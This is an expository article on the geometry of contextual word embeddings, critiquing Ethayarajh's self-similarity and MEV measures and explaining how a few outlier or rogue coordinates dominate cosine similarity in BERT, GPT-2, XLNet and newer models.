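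### What Ethayarajh found

Adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Ethayarajh called the fall almost monotonic in a post for the Stanford AI Lab blog. In ELMo it starts at exactly 1, because the input layer gives a word the same vector in every context. GPT-2 had the lowest values, and he described the vectors in its last layer as almost maximally context-specific. He thought the trend made sense because the upper layers of other networks are also more specialized, and because a model needs information about the context to predict the next word.

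Stopwords such as "the", "of" and "to" had among the lowest self-similarities in every layer. In ELMo, "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to" had the five lowest averages. These words don't have many meanings, so Ethayarajh inferred that the variety of a word's contexts drives the variation in its vectors, and that the models do not simply assign each word one of a few sense vectors.

The similarity between words in the same sentence changed with depth differently in each model. In ELMo, these words became more alike in the upper layers. In BERT they became less alike with depth, except in the final layer, but stayed above the baseline. In GPT-2 the adjusted intra-sentence similarity was close to 0 in most layers and highest at the input, where no word has yet influenced another. Ethayarajh took the BERT pattern as a sign of more nuanced contextualization than ELMo's, since words in the same sentence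 need not have similar meanings.

Later readers are most likely to remember the last result. Averaged over words, adjusted MEV was below 5% in every layer of every model, and Ethayarajh concluded that static embeddings would be a poor replacement for contextual ones even in the best case.

### A ceiling that drops as the cone narrows

Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so adjusted self-similarity cannot exceed 1 − B. This ceiling falls whenever a layer's average cosine rises, regardless of how the layer uses context. Ethayarajh does not discuss this limit, but it follows from his definition.

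Suppose a word's self-similarity is 0.60 in one layer, where the baseline is 0.10, and 0.99 in a higher layer, where the baseline is 0.95. The adjusted value falls from 0.50 to 0.04, which on Ethayarajh's reading means the word has become far more context-specific. But the adjusted value can be at most 0.90 in the lower layer and 0.05 in the higher one, so it has risen from 56% to 80% of its maximum, and the word's occurrences have become more alike relative to unrelated words.

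A simple model explains why the share of the range is the better comparison. Let each embedding be the sum of a common offset μ, a part w that depends only on the word, and a part c that depends only on the context. Suppose the word and context parts point in random directions, which in a high-dimensional space makes all three parts nearly perpendicular. Two occurrences of one word share μ and w, while two different words share only μ. With T = |μ|² + |w|² + |c|², this gives

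$$B=\frac{|\mu|^2}{T},\qquad \mathrm{SelfSim}=\frac{|\mu|^2+|w|^2}{T},\qquad \frac{\mathrm{SelfSim}-B}{1-B}=\frac{|w|^2}{|w|^2+|c|^2}$$

The ratio on the right does not involve the offset. Take |w|² = 3 and |c|² = 1. Without an offset, the baseline is 0, and the self-similarity and the difference are both 0.75. With the same w and c and an offset of squared length 96, the baseline is 0.96, the self-similarity is 0.99 and the difference is 0.03. The ratio is 0.75 in both cases, but subtracting the baseline makes the word look 25 times less stable across contexts when the offset is present.

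Timkey and van Schijndel estimated the average cosine in every layer from 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia tokens, which gives an idea of how much the ceiling changes in real models. The ceiling in the table is 1 minus that average.

| Layer | GPT-2 average cosine | GPT-2 ceiling | BERT average cosine | BERT ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.066 | 0.934 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.388 | 0.224 | 0.776 |
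| 4 | 0.549 | 0.451 | 0.283 | 0.717 |
| 6 | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.382 | 0.618 |
| 8 | 0.461 | 0.539 | 0.326 | 0.674 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.396 | 0.604 |
| 11 | 0.640 | 0.360 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| 12 | 0.885 | 0.115 | 0.370 | 0.630 |

BERT's ceiling on adjusted self-similarity drops by almost half between layer 0 and layer 11. A word that used 60% of the available range in both layers would score 0.56 in layer 0 and 0.30 in layer 11, so much of the decline in BERT could come from the ceiling alone. The near-zero value in GPT-2's last layer is almost guaranteed, because no word could score above 0.115 there. Ethayarajh's own average cosine for that layer was even closer to 1, which makes the ceiling lower still.

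The ceiling does not explain all of the decline in adjusted self-similarity. Between layers 2 and 8 of GPT-2, the ceiling rises from 0.388 to 0.539, while the baseline in Ethayarajh's data is roughly constant. He still found a decline over these layers, so raw self-similarity must have fallen. The two studies used different text, so the ceilings are only approximate for his sentences, but an error of a few hundredths would not change this conclusion.

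Dividing by 1 − B removes the effect of the common offset but not that of an outlier coordinate with a large variance. Suppose the word in the simple model above also has a coordinate that varies with the token's position, with a variance of 12. This adds 12 to |c|², and the ratio drops from 0.75 to 3/16, or 0.19, although every other coordinate is as stable as before. In BERT and GPT-2, vectors already depend on position at layer 0. Two occurrences of "dog" can therefore differ before any neighbouring word has influenced them, and this difference lowers self-similarity as if it came from context.

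The stopword result is more reliable than the trend with depth, because all the words in a layer share one baseline and subtracting it cannot change their order. However, the choice of text probably exaggerates the gap between stopwords and rarer words. The Semantic Textual Similarity tasks consist of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity, and many of the pairs are close paraphrases. Several of a rare word's few contexts may come from such pairs, while "the" occurs in sentences on many subjects. This difference fits Ethayarajh's explanation that variety of context matters.

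### Why the sentence results are hard to read

Intra-sentence similarity has a further problem, because its baseline is a different kind of quantity. The measure compares each word with the mean of its sentence, and that mean includes the word itself. The baseline compares words in pairs. For n vectors of length 1 whose average pairwise cosine is c, the definition works out to

$$\mathrm{IntraSim}=\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

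Ethayarajh's two example sentences about dogs have 8 and 10 words. In a perfectly isotropic space, ten unrelated words have an average pairwise cosine of 0 but an intra-sentence similarity of √(1/10), or about 0.32. The baseline is 0, so subtracting it leaves their similarity at 0.32.

For ELMo and BERT, Ethayarajh reports adjusted values above 0.20 in all but one layer. In a layer with an average cosine of 0.4, about that of BERT's layer 10 in the table, ten unrelated words would score 0.28. Values a little above 0.20 are therefore no evidence that words in the same sentence are more alike than random words. The expected score for unrelated words also falls as the average cosine rises, from 0.32 at 0 to 0.05 at 0.9, so BERT's decline with depth need not mean that words in the same sentence become less alike.

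GPT-2's scores, by contrast, are lower than expected. With an average cosine of 0.6, ten unrelated words should score about 0.20 after adjustment, but Ethayarajh found values close to 0. Unequal vector lengths may be the reason. If one vector in a sentence is much longer than the others, the sentence mean points almost in its direction, and the measure then reflects how similar the other words are to that one token. Domenichelli and colleagues found a compact group of sentence-initial tokens in GPT-2, which makes this explanation plausible, but neither study tested it.

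### Where the five per cent comes from

The claim that a static vector explains less than 5% of a word's variance conflicts with the formula for MEV. Ethayarajh does not derive the following bound, but it needs only his definitions. For n vectors of length 1, the squared singular values add up to n. The largest one, σ₁², is at least the sum of squared dot products with any chosen direction, including the direction of the vectors' mean m. The dot products with that direction average |m|, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Hence

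$$\mathrm{MEV}(w)\;\ge\;|m|^2=\frac{1+(n-1)\,\mathrm{SelfSim}(w)}{n}\;\ge\;\mathrm{SelfSim}(w)$$

where SelfSim is the raw value, before subtraction of the baseline. So MEV cannot be lower than self-similarity. If the vectors differ in length, the bound becomes an average cosine in which longer vectors count for more, and this would be much lower only if a word's longest vectors were also the least alike.

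In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, random words had an average cosine of about 0.6, and occurrences of the same word had a higher average cosine. MEV should therefore be above 60% in these layers, but Ethayarajh reports about 30% for layers 2 to 11. For BERT he reports a raw average MEV below 5% in every layer, although Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of 0.51 in layer 11 even for random pairs.

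The clearest case is ELMo's input layer, where every occurrence of a word has the same vector. The occurrence matrix therefore has a single non-zero singular value, and MEV is exactly 100%. Ethayarajh's blog post also gives 100% as the expected value without contextualization. Yet the paper reports an average raw MEV below 5% for all layers of ELMo, apparently including this one.

He may have subtracted each word's mean vector before computing the singular values. His definition does not mention this step, but he calls the result a principal component, and principal component analysis normally works on centred data, as Asperti (2020) describes in *Variance Loss in Variational Autoencoders*. Centring would change what the number means, because it removes exactly the part of the embeddings that a static vector could explain. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*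 (2024) shows that, for the embeddings of one token, the mean squared length equals the squared length of their mean plus their variance. The best static replacement for a word is its mean vector, which accounts for the first term.

For example, suppose a word's mean vector has squared length 9, and its occurrences vary around that mean with a total variance of 1, spread evenly over 768 directions. Without centring, the first direction accounts for about 90% of the total squared length. With centring and a very large number of occurrences, the first component accounts for 1/768 of the variance, or 0.13%. Replacing every occurrence with the mean vector would still lose only 10% of the squared length.

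However, centring alone does not explain the reported figures. A set of n vectors has at most n non-zero singular values, so the first accounts for at least 1/n of the total, or 1/(n − 1) after centring. Ethayarajh included words with as few as five contexts, for which the first component explains at least 20%, or 25% after centring. An average below 5% is possible only if most sampled words occurred in more than 20 contexts. But in most collections of text, the majority of words that occur at least five times occur fewer than 20 times.

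A mixed calculation would fit the evidence better. Suppose Ethayarajh found the first direction from uncentred vectors, which would put it close to the word's mean, and then measured how much the vectors vary along it around that mean. This variance could be tiny, with no lower limit of 1/n. In GPT-2 it could still reach 30%, because the outlier coordinates that give its vectors a large offset also have a large variance. Such a calculation would also explain why the directions were useful. Ethayarajh used each word's first principal component as a static embedding and tested it on nine benchmarks of word similarity, analogy and categorization. The components from BERT's first layer beat both GloVe and FastText on six of them. On SimLex-999, which uses human similarity ratings, they scored 0.315, against 0.194 for GloVe and 0.239 for FastText. A direction that captured only how a word varies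 around its mean would be unlikely to do so well. The paper does not describe the computation in enough detail to confirm this.

The formula as written would not show whether static vectors could replace contextual ones either. At an average cosine of 0.885, as in GPT-2's last layer, a single direction for the entire vocabulary accounts for at least 88% of the squared length if the vectors have equal lengths, but it could not replace word embeddings because it is the same for every word. Ethayarajh subtracted the baseline to correct for this, but the difference between two shares is not itself a share. If the raw MEV were 92% and the baseline 90%, the adjusted value would be 2%, even though the static vector had captured a fifth of what the common direction left unexplained. The relevant quantity is the share of variance around the layer's overall mean that depends on the word, which in the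 simple model above is |w|²/(|w|² + |c|²).

If the calculation was fully centred, a low figure would still be informative about word senses. Suppose a word had k senses, each with its own tight cluster of vectors. The cluster centres would span at most k − 1 directions, so the first component would explain at least 1/(k − 1) of the variance around the word's mean. A share below 5% would require more than 21 clusters, which would support Ethayarajh's view that the models do not choose from a short list of sense vectors.

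### The same measures without five coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis of self-similarity and intra-sentence similarity in an appendix. They used BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, another transformer from 2019 with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They computed both measures in every layer, with and without the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine. These five include the rogue dimensions, the few coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in these models.

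On the full vectors, Timkey and van Schijndel found the same extreme cases as Ethayarajh. In GPT-2 and XLNet, two occurrences of the same word appeared to be no more alike than two random tokens. Without the five coordinates, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model, so the maximum possible adjusted self-similarity was at least 0.75 everywhere. Occurrences of the same word were now much more alike than random tokens in all layers of all four models. Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that information about a word's identity survives to the final layer and does not give way to extremely contextualized vectors.

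Deleting the coordinates is unlikely to have produced this result. A coordinate that raises the average cosine of random pairs usually raises the cosine of same-word pairs too, so removing it lowers both. The high self-similarity that remains must come from the other 763 coordinates. One can also object that the deleted coordinates might carry real information about context, since they respond to a token's position and to full stops, which are aspects of context in a broad sense. But Timkey and van Schijndel found that GPT-2 and XLNet hardly use these coordinates for their predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between the coordinates' effect on cosine similarity and their effect on predictions was milder.

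Their result also offers a second explanation for why the benchmark scores of Ethayarajh's static vectors declined with depth. On SimLex-999, the score for BERT's vectors fell from 0.315 in layer 1 to 0.233 in layer 12, and the score for GPT-2's fell from 0.174 to 0.140. Ethayarajh attributed the decline to greater context-specificity, but a few coordinates with extreme values could also cause it, because they would dominate both the principal component of each word and the comparison between words.

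Intra-sentence similarity changed even more. After the outlier coordinates were deleted, it rose steadily with depth in all four models. Ethayarajh had found that words in the same sentence drifted apart in BERT and that GPT-2 showed no sentence effect, but neither pattern remained after the deletion. The transformers then behaved much as ELMo had in his study, although Timkey and van Schijndel did not include ELMo.

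This is the best available evidence that contextuality increases with depth in these models. The average cosine of random tokens was now low and similar across layers, so a changing cone can hardly explain the rise. We would also expect a rise from the way the residual stream works, because attention keeps adding information from the same passage to a sum that still contains the word's starting vector. On this account, words in a sentence become more alike, but each is still recognizable as the same word in other sentences.

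The stronger claim, that a word's vectors have almost nothing in common across contexts in the upper layers, does not hold. "Consistently high" self-similarity is compatible with a gentle decline, so Ethayarajh may still have been right about the direction of the trend in some models. Self-similarity also falls from the input to the first layers in ELMo, where it starts at exactly 1 and can only decrease once context enters.

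### Models since 2019

Recent studies have measured components of Ethayarajh's argument in newer models, but not self-similarity itself. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared BERT, Sheared-Llama-1.3B (a pruned version of Llama 2), and three variants of Sheared-Llama that can attend to the text on both sides of a token. Two of the variants also had contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes those of other sentences apart. They sampled words from the Word-in-Context dataset, in which each item uses one target word in two sentences.

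The average cosine of random words in the Llama models jumped in the second layer, then fell and stayed fairly stable through the middle layers. It rose towards the end in all but one model. In BERT it rose throughout. Similarity between words in the same sentence increased with depth in the variant with two-sided attention alone and in the one with supervised contrastive training, which learns from labelled sentence pairs. Random words were also most alike in these two variants, so the increase is weak evidence of shared context. The variant with unsupervised contrastive training is more interesting because random words became less alike than in the base model while words from the same sentence stayed about as similar, so the gap between the two must have widened.

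Feng and colleagues also tested whether differences between two occurrences of a word reflect a difference in meaning, which self-similarity cannot establish. They used a classifier to predict whether the sense was the same from the cosine between the two target words' vectors. They tested only the final layer, so the results don't show whether contextuality rises with depth. In the base Llama models, the cosine worked about as well as richer comparisons of the two vectors. After contrastive training, it became the most consistent of the three inputs they tried, and with Sheared-Llama it beat both versions of BERT. The cosine between two occurrences of a word thus carries some information about sense, but how much depends on training that reshapes the space.

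The baseline varies so much between newer models that the adjusted measure would give very different curves. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports the average cosine between the final-token vectors of different prompts. It was about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 for Pythia, and it barely changed across the layers measured, which excluded the last. With baselines like these, the ceiling on adjusted self-similarity would be roughly constant with depth, at about 0.8 for Llama and Mistral and about 0.2 for Pythia. The ceiling could then not explain a decline within one model, but a comparison between Llama and Pythia would be meaningless.

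In other decoder models, the baseline peaks in the middle layers. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* cites a 2024 study by Razzhigaev and colleagues that found this bell-shaped profile, and most of the models that Holmström and colleagues measured also have it. Their average cosines exceed 0.85 in the middle layers, so adjusted self-similarity could not exceed 0.15 there but could be higher in the final layers. Ethayarajh's calculation could then make words appear to become less context-specific in the final layers, the reverse of what he found in GPT-2, even if the balance between word and context had not changed.

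## How a few coordinates come to dominate cosine similarity

Five of 768 coordinates can account for most of a layer's average cosine because a cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, and a single term can outweigh all the others.

### Splitting the average cosine

Coordinate i contributes uᵢvᵢ/(|u||v|) to the cosine similarity of u and v. Timkey and van Schijndel average each coordinate's contribution over many random pairs, then divide it by the layer's average cosine similarity to get the coordinate's share. The shares sum to 100%, so if all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

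The average cosine is the squared length of the mean m of the unit vectors, so coordinate i contributes mᵢ² to the average. A coordinate that averages 0 across the unit vectors contributes nothing, however widely its values vary.

A coordinate contributes the square of its size to a vector's squared length. If one coordinate is *a* times as large as each of the other *d* − 1, it accounts for *a*²/(*a*² + *d* − 1) of the total. It accounts for half when it is about 28 times as large as the others in a vector with 768 coordinates, or 64 times in one with 4,096.

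Timkey and van Schijndel ran 85,000 tokens from random English Wikipedia articles through BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet in sequences of 128 tokens, then drew their 500,000 token pairs from these tokens. They computed each coordinate's average contribution in every layer, and did the same with word2vec and GloVe for comparison.

In XLNet's layer 11, one coordinate supplied 99.6% of an average cosine of 0.981, so it held at least 97% of the squared length of a typical vector. In BERT's layer 11, one coordinate supplied 88% of the average cosine. GPT-2 had no single dominant coordinate until its last layer. In layer 11, three coordinates supplied about 27% each, and in layer 12 one of those three supplied 76%. Neither word2vec nor GloVe had a dominant coordinate.

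The dominant coordinate emerges at different depths in different models. In XLNet, a single coordinate contributed at most 4% of the average cosine similarity in layer 2, 41% in layer 4 and 91% in layer 6. In BERT, the largest contribution was already 79% in layer 2. In RoBERTa, one coordinate contributed 73% in layer 0, but the average cosine similarity there was only 0.14.

Deleting a coordinate shortens the vectors, so we cannot tell from its share of the cosine how similar they would be without it. Take u = (10, 1, 0) and v = (10, 1, 1). The first coordinate contributes 0.985 to their cosine and the second only 0.01. Without the first coordinate, the cosine is 0.71, because the second coordinate's product of 1 is now divided by much smaller lengths. This is why deleting five coordinates left an average cosine of up to 0.25, even in layers where the other coordinates had contributed far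 less.

### A constant coordinate and a varying one

A coordinate can contribute almost all of the average cosine similarity and still do little harm, because the harm depends on whether its value varies from token to token.

Suppose each vector has 100 ordinary coordinates with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so its squared length is about 100. If related words have a dot product of 50 and unrelated words a dot product of 0, their cosines are about 0.5 and 0. Adding one coordinate with a value of 30 to every vector adds 900 to its squared length, bringing it to about 1,000.

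If the extra coordinate is always +30, it adds 900 to every dot product. Related pairs score 950/1,000 = 0.95 and unrelated pairs score 900/1,000 = 0.90. The average cosine is very high, and the gap between related and unrelated pairs shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05. This affects anyone who uses a fixed threshold, but the ranking stays the same.

If the coordinate is +30 for some tokens and −30 for others, it adds 900 to the dot product when the signs match and subtracts 900 when they differ. A related pair with opposite signs scores (50 − 900)/1,000 = −0.85, while an unrelated pair with matching signs scores 0.90. The score depends almost entirely on this one coordinate. If both signs are equally common, the coordinate contributes nothing to the average cosine, so the average can't be used to detect the problem.

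Real outlier coordinates can fall between these extremes. If a coordinate is +30 for 95% of tokens and −30 for the other 5%, it contributes 0.73 to the average cosine, as a large constant would, but it also causes nearly all of the variation in the scores. Its effects on the average and on the variation therefore both have to be measured.

### Testing which case holds

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much the scores depend on the dominant coordinates. They computed the cosines of the same 500,000 pairs with and without the largest contributors, then calculated the squared correlation (r²) between the two sets of scores. In the example with a constant +30, r² is 1. With random signs, it is below 0.001 if half of the pairs are related.

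| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of top coordinate | Share of top three | r² without one | r² without three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 28% | 81% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 69% | 70% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
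| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 98% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10% | 30% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, deleting one coordinate left the new cosine similarities almost unrelated to the old ones. In GPT-2's layer 12, the top coordinate supplied 76% of the average cosine, but r² between the similarities before and after its deletion was still 0.819, so much of its effect was nearly constant across pairs. r² fell to 0.232 only when three coordinates were deleted. In GPT-2's middle layers, r² stayed between about 0.7 and 0.8 even with three coordinates deleted, so cosine similarity still depended on much of the vector.

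The published figures contain two apparent mistakes. For all four transformers, r² is identical to three decimals whether three or five coordinates are removed, so one of the two columns is probably a copy. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the test with Euclidean distance, removing the coordinates with the largest variance. For RoBERTa and XLNet, the Euclidean figures match the cosine figures in every layer. Two different measures are unlikely to agree so exactly, and it is unclear which set is correct.

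A separate result supports the low value for XLNet. In its last layer, the dominant coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others have a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. The squares of the other 767 coordinates therefore sum to only about 460, compared with 32,400 for the dominant one. If the dominant coordinate were 180 for every token, the average cosine would be almost 0.99. The measured average was 0.884, so the coordinate must be very different for some tokens. The gap could be explained if it had the opposite sign for about 3% of tokens, or were near 0 for about 7%.

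In layer 12 of BERT, deleting one coordinate reduced r² to 0.213 for cosine but only to 0.990 for Euclidean distance. A large mean can explain this, because it magnifies the effect of fluctuations on the dot product but not on the distance. Suppose a coordinate is 16 for one token and 19 for another. The difference adds 9 to the squared distance between them. If a third token also has 16, the coordinate contributes 256 to its dot product with the first token and 304 to its dot product with the second, a gap of 48. With 768 ordinary coordinates of variance 1, the dot products of unrelated vectors have a standard deviation of about 28 and their squared distances one of about 78, so 48 is a large change in the dot product and 9 is a small change in the squared distance.

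A few coordinates can also dominate Euclidean distance more than they dominate cosine similarity. In layer 9 of GPT-2, r² fell to 0.002 for distance after deleting the three coordinates with the largest variance, but only to 0.490 for cosine after deleting the three largest contributors.

A low r² does not quite prove Timkey and van Schijndel's conclusion that the pairs that count as similar change completely when a few coordinates are missing. A small group of unusual tokens can produce a low r² while most comparisons remain sound. In the example where 5% of tokens have −30, r² is only about 0.002, but about 90% of pairs have matching signs, and the order among those pairs is exactly what the other 100 coordinates would give. A rank correlation within each group of tokens would have distinguished this case from one where the ordering really changes. They also found that cosines agreed better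 with human similarity ratings after they corrected for the outlier coordinates, which is evidence that the ordering does suffer.

The test could also miss some harmful coordinates, because it deletes the ones that contribute most to the average cosine. A coordinate with a mean near 0 and a very large variance would not be among them.

### What the coordinates respond to

Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the highest-variance coordinate in each layer for 10,000 tokens. Many of the distributions had two peaks, one for ordinary tokens and one for either full stops or tokens at position 0, the start of the input. The same coordinate often had two peaks in successive layers, as one would expect when each layer only adds to the residual stream.

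The effect on similarity is clear in GPT-2, where two tokens at position 0 had an average cosine above 0.99 in layers 2 to 11, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Because no text comes before them, the vectors at position 0 depend only on the token and its position, yet those of different words were almost parallel. RoBERTa showed the same pattern, with an average of 0.56 for tokens elsewhere.

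Two tokens may therefore have a high cosine similarity only because each is the first in its sequence, or a low one only because one of them is a full stop. Full stops are common in prose and could be the few per cent of unusual tokens that seem necessary to explain XLNet's average cosine similarity, although Timkey and van Schijndel did not test this.

### Dominant in the cosine, minor in the predictions

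If a few coordinates determine which vectors look similar, they might also determine what the model does. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by ablation, which means setting part of a network to a fixed value and observing what changes. They set one coordinate at a time to 0 in each of the last four layers and compared the model's predicted word probabilities with the original ones over 10,000 predictions. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

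In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no influence on the predictions. In XLNet, one coordinate accounted for nearly the whole cosine but a negligible part of the total change in predictions from ablation. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Ablating an outlier coordinate often changed the predictions more than ablating an ordinary one did, but the outliers' influence was still far smaller than their share of the cosine.

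Timkey and van Schijndel ablated a coordinate by setting its layer-normalization weight and bias to 0. Before applying these, layer normalization divides the vector by a standard deviation computed over all coordinates, including the ablated one. In GPT-2, a very large coordinate therefore still shrinks all the others, even though the next part of the model receives 0 in its place. The ablation tests whether the model uses the coordinate's value directly, but not whether it relies on the coordinate to set the scale of the rest.

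Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, provide evidence that the scale matters. They predicted each common token's average vector from layer to layer, using average attention patterns in place of the real ones. A small error in a rogue coordinate changed the normalization, which disturbed every other coordinate in the next step. Holding the rogue coordinates at their average values raised the final-layer cosine between predicted and true vectors, measured after subtracting the mean, from 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 and from 0.70 to 0.82 in Gemma-2-2B. It did not raise the cosine in two Llama models, where the errors had another source.

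The ablation also covered only the last four layers, so a coordinate could still be important in earlier ones. Other ablation studies have found large effects. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) reports that masking the most critical coordinate of Qwen3-8B lowered its performance by 51.3% on average, although that study identified the coordinate by its effect on performance, not by its share of the cosine.

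### Is anisotropy an artefact?

Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of cosine similarity's sensitivity to a few outlier coordinates, not a global property of the embedding space. Their evidence for the outlier coordinates is strong. One to three coordinates supplied most of the average cosine similarity in the later layers of all four transformers they tested, but not in the static models.

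The common offset is not an artefact, however, since rotating the vectors to spread it evenly over all 768 coordinates would leave the average cosine unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the offset nearly coincides with a few of the model's coordinate axes. This makes it easy to find and remove, but the vectors still lie in a cone as long as those coordinates are present. Some of the offset also remains after they are deleted. An average cosine of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees from the cone's axis, compared with nearly 90 degrees if there were no offset.

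Timkey and van Schijndel's experiments provide little evidence about concentrated variance. The average cosine can miss it entirely, so the low averages after the deletion do not show that the other 763 coordinates vary evenly. One could test this by computing the participation ratio with and without the outliers, which they did not do. The ratio would probably change a great deal in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where they found that the outlier coordinates also have exceptionally high variance.

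Their conclusion is therefore right about similarity scores, since a high average cosine in these models does not mean that unrelated words have similar values in every coordinate. But it is too strong as a claim about the geometry itself.

### Newer and larger models

Recent models also have outlier coordinates. Adler and colleagues counted a coordinate as rogue if its typical size was more than 15 times the layer's median in at least one layer. By this criterion, GPT-2 has 10 rogue coordinates out of 768, Gemma-2-2B has 25 out of 2,304, Llama-3.1-8B has 14 out of 4,096, and Qwen3-14B has 53 out of 5,120.

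These counts do not show that the coordinates dominate the cosine. A coordinate 15 times as large as each of the others would hold 23% of the squared length in GPT-2 but only 4% in Qwen3-14B, because Qwen3-14B has more coordinates. Many rogue coordinates are far above the threshold, but in a wider model an outlier must be larger to hold the same share of the squared length.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports the share of variance in the most variable coordinate for 19 models. The table shows some of these figures. They are for sentence embeddings, which average the token vectors or take one of them, so they are not directly comparable with figures for individual tokens.

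| Model | Share of variance in top coordinate | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41% | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 0.572 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14% | 0.753 |
| RoBERTa | 8.4% | 0.954 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 0.466 |
| BERT | 1.5% | 0.549 |
| E5-large | 0.2% | 0.696 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.3% | 0.016 |

Developers fine-tuned E5-large and all-mpnet-base to produce sentence embeddings for comparison by cosine. E5-large has a higher average cosine than Qwen2.5-7B, but none of its coordinates varies much more than the others. Parupudi found that no other simple similarity measure beat cosine by a useful margin on the ten models, including E5-large, whose top coordinate held less than 1% of the variance. E5-large thus resembles the example with a constant +30, where scores are high but their order is still informative.

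On the nine models with a larger variance share, some measures that are less sensitive to extreme values did beat cosine. Parupudi then removed the top ten principal components from these models. The correlation between cosine scores and the reference labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the best alternative measure shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. This control, which Timkey and van Schijndel did not have, makes it much less likely that any deletion of similar size would have had the same effect.

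The size of the extreme values varies greatly between model families. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), a study of 25 models, found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. It also found that a few principal components explained more than 90% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, and that this collapse in dimensionality coincided with the outlier values. Llama's effective dimensionality, by contrast, declined gradually.

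The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because Li and Subramani recorded values only at the words they were studying. Llama-3's tokenizer normally puts a special marker before the text, while Qwen2.5's does not, so the first word of a sentence can be at position 0 only in Qwen2.5. If Llama's largest values occur at the marker, their measurements would miss them.

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) recorded activations at every token of a 5,000-text corpus. The peak was 7,968 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which agrees with Li and Subramani's figure, 17,664 for Qwen3-8B, and 696,320 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The newer Qwen3.5 models had peaks between about a hundred and the low thousands. Within a family the peak usually rose with model size, but the differences between families were much larger.

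An extreme value in one coordinate can determine the cosine similarity between tokens that share it without affecting comparisons between other tokens. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one coordinate reached 7,968 at a token where the median absolute value was 13.9. If the other coordinates are roughly normally distributed, the largest one accounts for about 99% of that vector's squared length, so two such tokens would have a cosine near 1 whatever the words were.

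The effect on a real analysis therefore has to be checked for each model. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compares the directions that represent negation in different languages. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, one extreme coordinate made these directions look much more alike across languages. In Gemma-3-1B, the extreme coordinate made them look less alike because its size differed between languages, and removing it raised the average cosine from 0.540 to 0.642. In the Qwen and Llama models, removing the largest coordinate changed the average by at most 0.002. Researchers usually compute such a direction by subtracting one average vector from another, which cancels any large value the two share. This may be why the Qwen and Llama models were hardly affected.

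## What the outlier coordinates do in the model and where they come from

Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity near the output of GPT-2 and XLNet, and the models' predictions hardly changed. But when researchers removed extreme coordinates from every layer of a model, it stopped working. These results are compatible, but the literature is hard to follow because the terms "rogue dimension", "outlier dimension" and "massive activation" have overlapping but different meanings.

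### Rogue dimensions, outlier dimensions and massive activations

A rogue dimension of an embedding space has a mean far from zero or a very large variance, so it dominates cosine similarity.

Outlier coordinates stand out in the model's parameters. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) examined the layer normalization at the end of each BERT layer. They called a coordinate an outlier if, in at least half of the layers, its weight and bias were both at least three standard deviations from their respective means across coordinates.

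A massive activation, a term Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an extremely large value of one coordinate at one token. As Chen and colleagues restate Sun and colleagues' test, the value must exceed 100 in absolute size and be more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same token's vector.

| Term | What is extreme | At which tokens | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue dimension | A coordinate's mean or variance in the embeddings | Most tokens, or a large group of them | Share of the average cosine, or typical size relative to the layer's median |
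| Outlier dimension | A coordinate's normalization weight and bias | All tokens, because they share these parameters | Three standard deviations from the mean, in half of the layers |
| Massive activation | One value of one coordinate | A few, usually the first token or a delimiter | Above 100 and over 1,000 times the median |

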